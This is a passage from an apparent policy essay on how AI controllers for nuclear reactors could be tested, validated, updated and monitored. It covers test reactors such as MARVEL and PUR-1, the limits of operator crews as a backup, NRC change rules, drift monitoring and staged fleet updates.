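An AI that controls feedwater should go through the tests that affect feedwater. The easiest way is to connect it, in shadow operation or under a guard, whenever a plant runs such a test for another reason. Extra trips just to test the AI would be hard to justify. Using the earlier example's figures, ten of them would use up ten years of the AI's risk allowance.

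Some faults affect only the AI, and staff can cause these much more safely. They could send it a frozen water-level signal while the crew, the guard and the protection system still receive the real one. They could also delay its measurements by ten seconds, unplug its computer or restart it during a change in power.

The NRC advises against testing in conditions that nobody has analysed or that fall outside the assumptions of the plant's accident analysis. Nor will anybody break a steam generator tube, leave a relief valve open for two hours or switch off the emergency feedwater to test the AI, because that would do real damage. So the emergencies in which an AI's judgement would matter most can only be tested in simulators and scaled-down experiments, even if control is handed over in stages.

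### What small test reactors can add

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) can try some of the tests on smaller machines first. One has no nuclear fuel but has four real motors for control drums, with lights in place of the core and light sensors in place of neutron detectors, according to INL's *Advanced Controls for Advanced Reactors* (2025). A developer could find wiring and timing faults there, though lights don't behave like hot fuel.

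Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, comes next. INL's autonomous controller for it, ACORN, forecasts what the reactor will do and chooses the best action. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) proposes testing it with deliberate faults. ACORN would have to hold power steady despite a noisy sensor, a rod whose position drifts, falsified data or a blocked connection, and recover from an unexpected change in reactivity. By March 2026, the team had moved the auxiliary rod remotely and set up two-way communication, but hadn't started evaluating the system with human operators.

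Agarwal also lists a hardware demonstration in progress at the Neutron Radiography Reactor (NRAD), a 250-kilowatt research reactor at INL. NRAD has produced images of used nuclear fuel since 1977, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Neutron Radiography Reactor* (2023). It is a TRIGA, a type of reactor whose power falls as its fuel heats up. Such a reactor is useful for this work because it starts up daily, changes power often and is inherently safe, according to the University of Texas' *NETL TRIGA Digital Twin*. A few weeks at such a reactor could provide more start-ups than a power plant has in years.

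MARVEL, a microreactor that INL is building, would be closer to a commercial reactor. *MARVEL Overview and Mission* (Abou-Jaoude, 2026) describes a reactor about 15 feet tall that produces 85 kilowatts of heat, with two operators and control drums around the core. A sodium-potassium mixture circulates through it without pumps. MARVEL is meant to test autonomous control, among other technologies, and GE Vernova has proposed demonstrating remote and autonomous operation, according to World Nuclear News' *First projects selected for INL reactor experiments*. The Prometheus project also plans to use data from NRAD and MARVEL to check its digital twins.

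MARVEL's fuel reached INL in November 2026, according to J News Network's automated local news report *TRIGA fuel for DOE’s MARVEL microreactor delivered to Idaho National Laboratory* (2026). The next milestone is "dry criticality", a first chain reaction without coolant. One INL document gives December 2026 for this and another gives 2027. Nuclear Engineering International's *MARVEL cleared for dry criticality* also gives 2027, with full power by 2028. In Abou-Jaoude's timeline from March, the coolant and electricity generation follow in mid-2028 and heat for industrial processes in mid-2029. The dry experiment will check the physics models of the core, but an AI can't learn or demonstrate much about removing heat without coolant. Useful tests of autonomous control at working temperature therefore seem unlikely before 2028.

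Results from these reactors would carry over best for the parts that don't depend on size, such as data links, the switch to a fallback, resistance to false data and human supervision of the AI. They carry over poorly for cooling, because MARVEL's decay heat just after shutdown would be about 5 kilowatts, compared with 180 megawatts for the large reactor in the first section. MARVEL also has no pressurizer, so it can't reproduce the misleading readings one can give. In a large core, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, can make the power swing slowly from one end to the other, but MARVEL's core is too small for this.

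Small reactors are also forgiving of control errors. MARVEL is designed to regulate itself, so a mediocre controller might do well there. Each trial should include a run with the control drums held still, to show how much of the result came from the AI.

### Is the crew really a backup?

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing control-room design, already calls for testing people and equipment together, a step known as integrated system validation. Crews who didn't help with the design work through realistic scenarios on a full-scope simulator, using the finished displays, controls and procedures. The testers set the pass criteria beforehand, then measure what happened to the plant, how well the crew did its tasks, whether it understood the situation and how heavy its workload was.

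Crews would validate the exact version of the AI along with the rest of the control room. The scenarios should include obvious failures, such as a blank screen, and hard-to-notice ones, such as an AI that keeps smoothly steering the water level towards the wrong value.

Experiments suggest that people are poor at catching the quiet failures. In a 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when its reliability varied, presumably because they trusted it less when it varied. A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments similarly found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation failed.

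Taking over also takes time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They only had to steer a car on a motorway, while a reactor crew would also have to work out what the AI had been doing and why. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew could still fly the aircraft but stalled it, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

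There is less evidence from nuclear operators, but it is more encouraging. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that licensed operators in a realistic plant simulator did not show the expected trade-off. Professionals who work as a team, with good displays and years of training, may do better than students at a screen. But it would be unwise to assume they would do as well with an AI that fails in unfamiliar ways.

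A crew's value as a backup depends on how many of the AI's dangerous mistakes the crew misses. If the AI makes f of these mistakes a year and the crew misses a share h, then f·h get through. To claim a tenfold reduction, the owner must show that h is at most 0.1, which at 95 percent confidence takes 29 trials with no misses, or 46 with one. That many trials is feasible, but each crew can be properly surprised only once or twice. A plant with six crews couldn't collect enough trials by itself, so owners who use the same AI would have to pool their results.

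The crew also can't be the backup for anything fast. In the feedwater example from the section on runtime guards, the water level could fall from 28 percent to the trip limit in 16 seconds. Some of the drivers would have been too slow for that, even with nothing to diagnose. The guard and the protection system have to cover those seconds. Sizewell B's designers took this approach by giving automatic systems prime responsibility for the first 30 minutes. After that, a human backup is plausible, provided an alarm independent of the AI alerts the crew.

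Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. A crew that watches a nearly perfect AI feedwater controller for five years will probably be worse at controlling feedwater by the end. The owner should therefore switch the AI off for regular periods of manual operation and repeat the surprise tests in each training cycle.

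### When the AI or the plant changes

The NRC treats a large enough change to a plant as a reason to retest it. Its *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* covers plants whose owners want to run them at much higher power. According to the NRC, the tests should confirm that the owner has built the modifications properly and can run the plant safely in the new conditions. An AI controller would need retesting after much smaller changes.

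| Change | Problem | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Behaviour may change anywhere | The full simulator test, regression tests and a period of shadow operation |
| An error found in the training data | The approved policy may have learned it | Tests in the affected conditions, even if nobody retrains |
| New fuel | Rods and temperature affect the power differently | A check that the new core is within the range already tested, then hold points during the restart |
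| A new valve or sensor | The delay or measurement error may differ | Measurements of the new part, then a hardware-in-the-loop test |
| New instructions, guard or surrounding software | Earlier results applied to the old combination | Tests of the new combination |

Plants refuel every 18 to 24 months, so training one policy for a range of cores would be better than retraining it for each new core.

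Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets a US plant owner make many changes without the NRC's prior approval. The owner must apply for a licence amendment if the change affects the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, and the possibility of a new type of accident. The rule also covers tests that the plant's safety report doesn't describe, so it would apply to many trials of an AI as well as to later updates.

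These questions are hard to answer for a retrained network. An owner who can't estimate the network's failure probability before or after retraining can't easily show that the difference is minimal. In 2018 the NRC clarified that owners could make a qualitative argument for some digital equipment, based on its design, the quality of its development and its operating history. But a newly retrained network's operating history was recorded with its old weights.

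Owners make the 50.59 judgement themselves and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If an owner decided that monthly retraining needed no amendment, the plant could run two dozen versions of the controller before the NRC read about the first, although inspectors could ask for the records sooner. A sensible licence condition would require advance notice of any change to the weights.

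Freezing the controller's weights makes staged handover and continued approval manageable. A controller that keeps learning during operation never has a fixed version to approve, but there are good reasons to let it learn. Agarwal describes how ACORN, in simulations, can update its predictive models online to compensate when part of the reactor's cooling fails. A fixed model might be wrong then. One compromise is to let the forecasts adapt within set bounds while the limits on the controller's actions stay fixed. Another is to let a copy learn in shadow operation and replace the approved version only after the copy passes the tests.

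Tests of an updated policy would include regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version to find anything that has become worse. The average score isn't enough, because a policy can improve on average while failing scenarios it used to pass. Suppose the old policy failed 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 50. The new policy may have fixed 90 of the old failures and introduced 40 new ones. If one of those 40 is a loss of feedwater at full power, the owner shouldn't install the new policy. The examiner should also add new scenarios at every update.

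The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Under the FDA's final guidance from December 2024, the plan has three parts: the changes the maker intends, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

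A plan for a feedwater policy might allow retraining after the plant replaces a valve, provided the inputs, outputs and operating envelope stayed the same. It would set the tests and pass marks in advance and require the old version to remain installed as a fallback. It couldn't allow the policy to start moving control rods. Such a plan seems well suited to the one-loop stage. It is riskier for wider control, because nobody can list in advance all the ways that retraining might change how several loops interact, so the pre-approved tests could miss some of them.

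### Duties after approval

**Drift monitoring.** The plant wears, and the AI's picture of it slowly goes out of date. A standard statistical check can catch this early. Let zₖ be the day's average error in the AI's forecasts, measured in standard deviations from its normal value, and keep a running total:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − 0.5)

Small errors cancel out, but a steady shift accumulates. If the alarm is set at 5 and the daily errors are independent and normally distributed, a shift of one standard deviation triggers it after about ten days, and false alarms occur about once every two and a half years. The owner mustn't reset the "normal value" after every alarm, or the AI could drift a long way in small steps.

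**Incident reporting.** US plants have to report a reactor trip within hours, but not necessarily a dangerous command that a guard blocked, which is the more useful warning. The rule that makes suppliers report defects mainly covers safety-related parts, so an AI in the ordinary controls could fall outside it. Owners should report every action by the guard, every unplanned takeover by the crew and every missed handover to a database that all users of the same AI can see.

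An AI controller should be re-examined every year, as human operators are, on scenarios its developer hasn't seen. Its result can change even if its weights are frozen, because the examiner may have learned from other plants which faults to test.

Agarwal's proposed cybersecurity tests for PUR-1 include a worst case in which false data and a blocked connection occur together. Such tests matter most for a remote controller, because a plant that loses the link also loses the controller. Testers should also attack the update process, because anyone who can send a false update could change the AI at every plant at once.

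Owners can limit the harm from a bad update, malicious or not, by installing it at a few plants first. If a flaw appears about once a month at each plant, a one-month trial at three plants has a 95 percent chance of revealing it before the other 97 in a fleet of 100 install the update. If it appears once in ten years at each plant, the chance is only about 2.5 percent. A staged release therefore protects against common faults, but most rare ones will appear only after the whole fleet has installed the update.

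When an AI controller fails at one site, the regulator has to decide how fast to withdraw it everywhere else. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting. After automatic flight-control software contributed to a crash in October 2018, the US aviation regulator let the aircraft keep flying and reminded pilots how to counter the fault, in effect relying on the crew as the backup. It grounded the fleet only after a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

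For reactors, if the AI controller has a dangerous fault at one plant, the default should be to remove the same version from control at all of them within hours, until an investigation shows that the others are safe. A hundred large reactors supply about as much power as the entire US nuclear fleet, or nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, and shutting them all down together could endanger the grid that powers their own cooling pumps. The plants would therefore have to keep running on conventional controls, with enough licensed people who are still in practice to run all of them at once. An owner that cuts its staff because the AI works well may not have enough people to run its plants without it.
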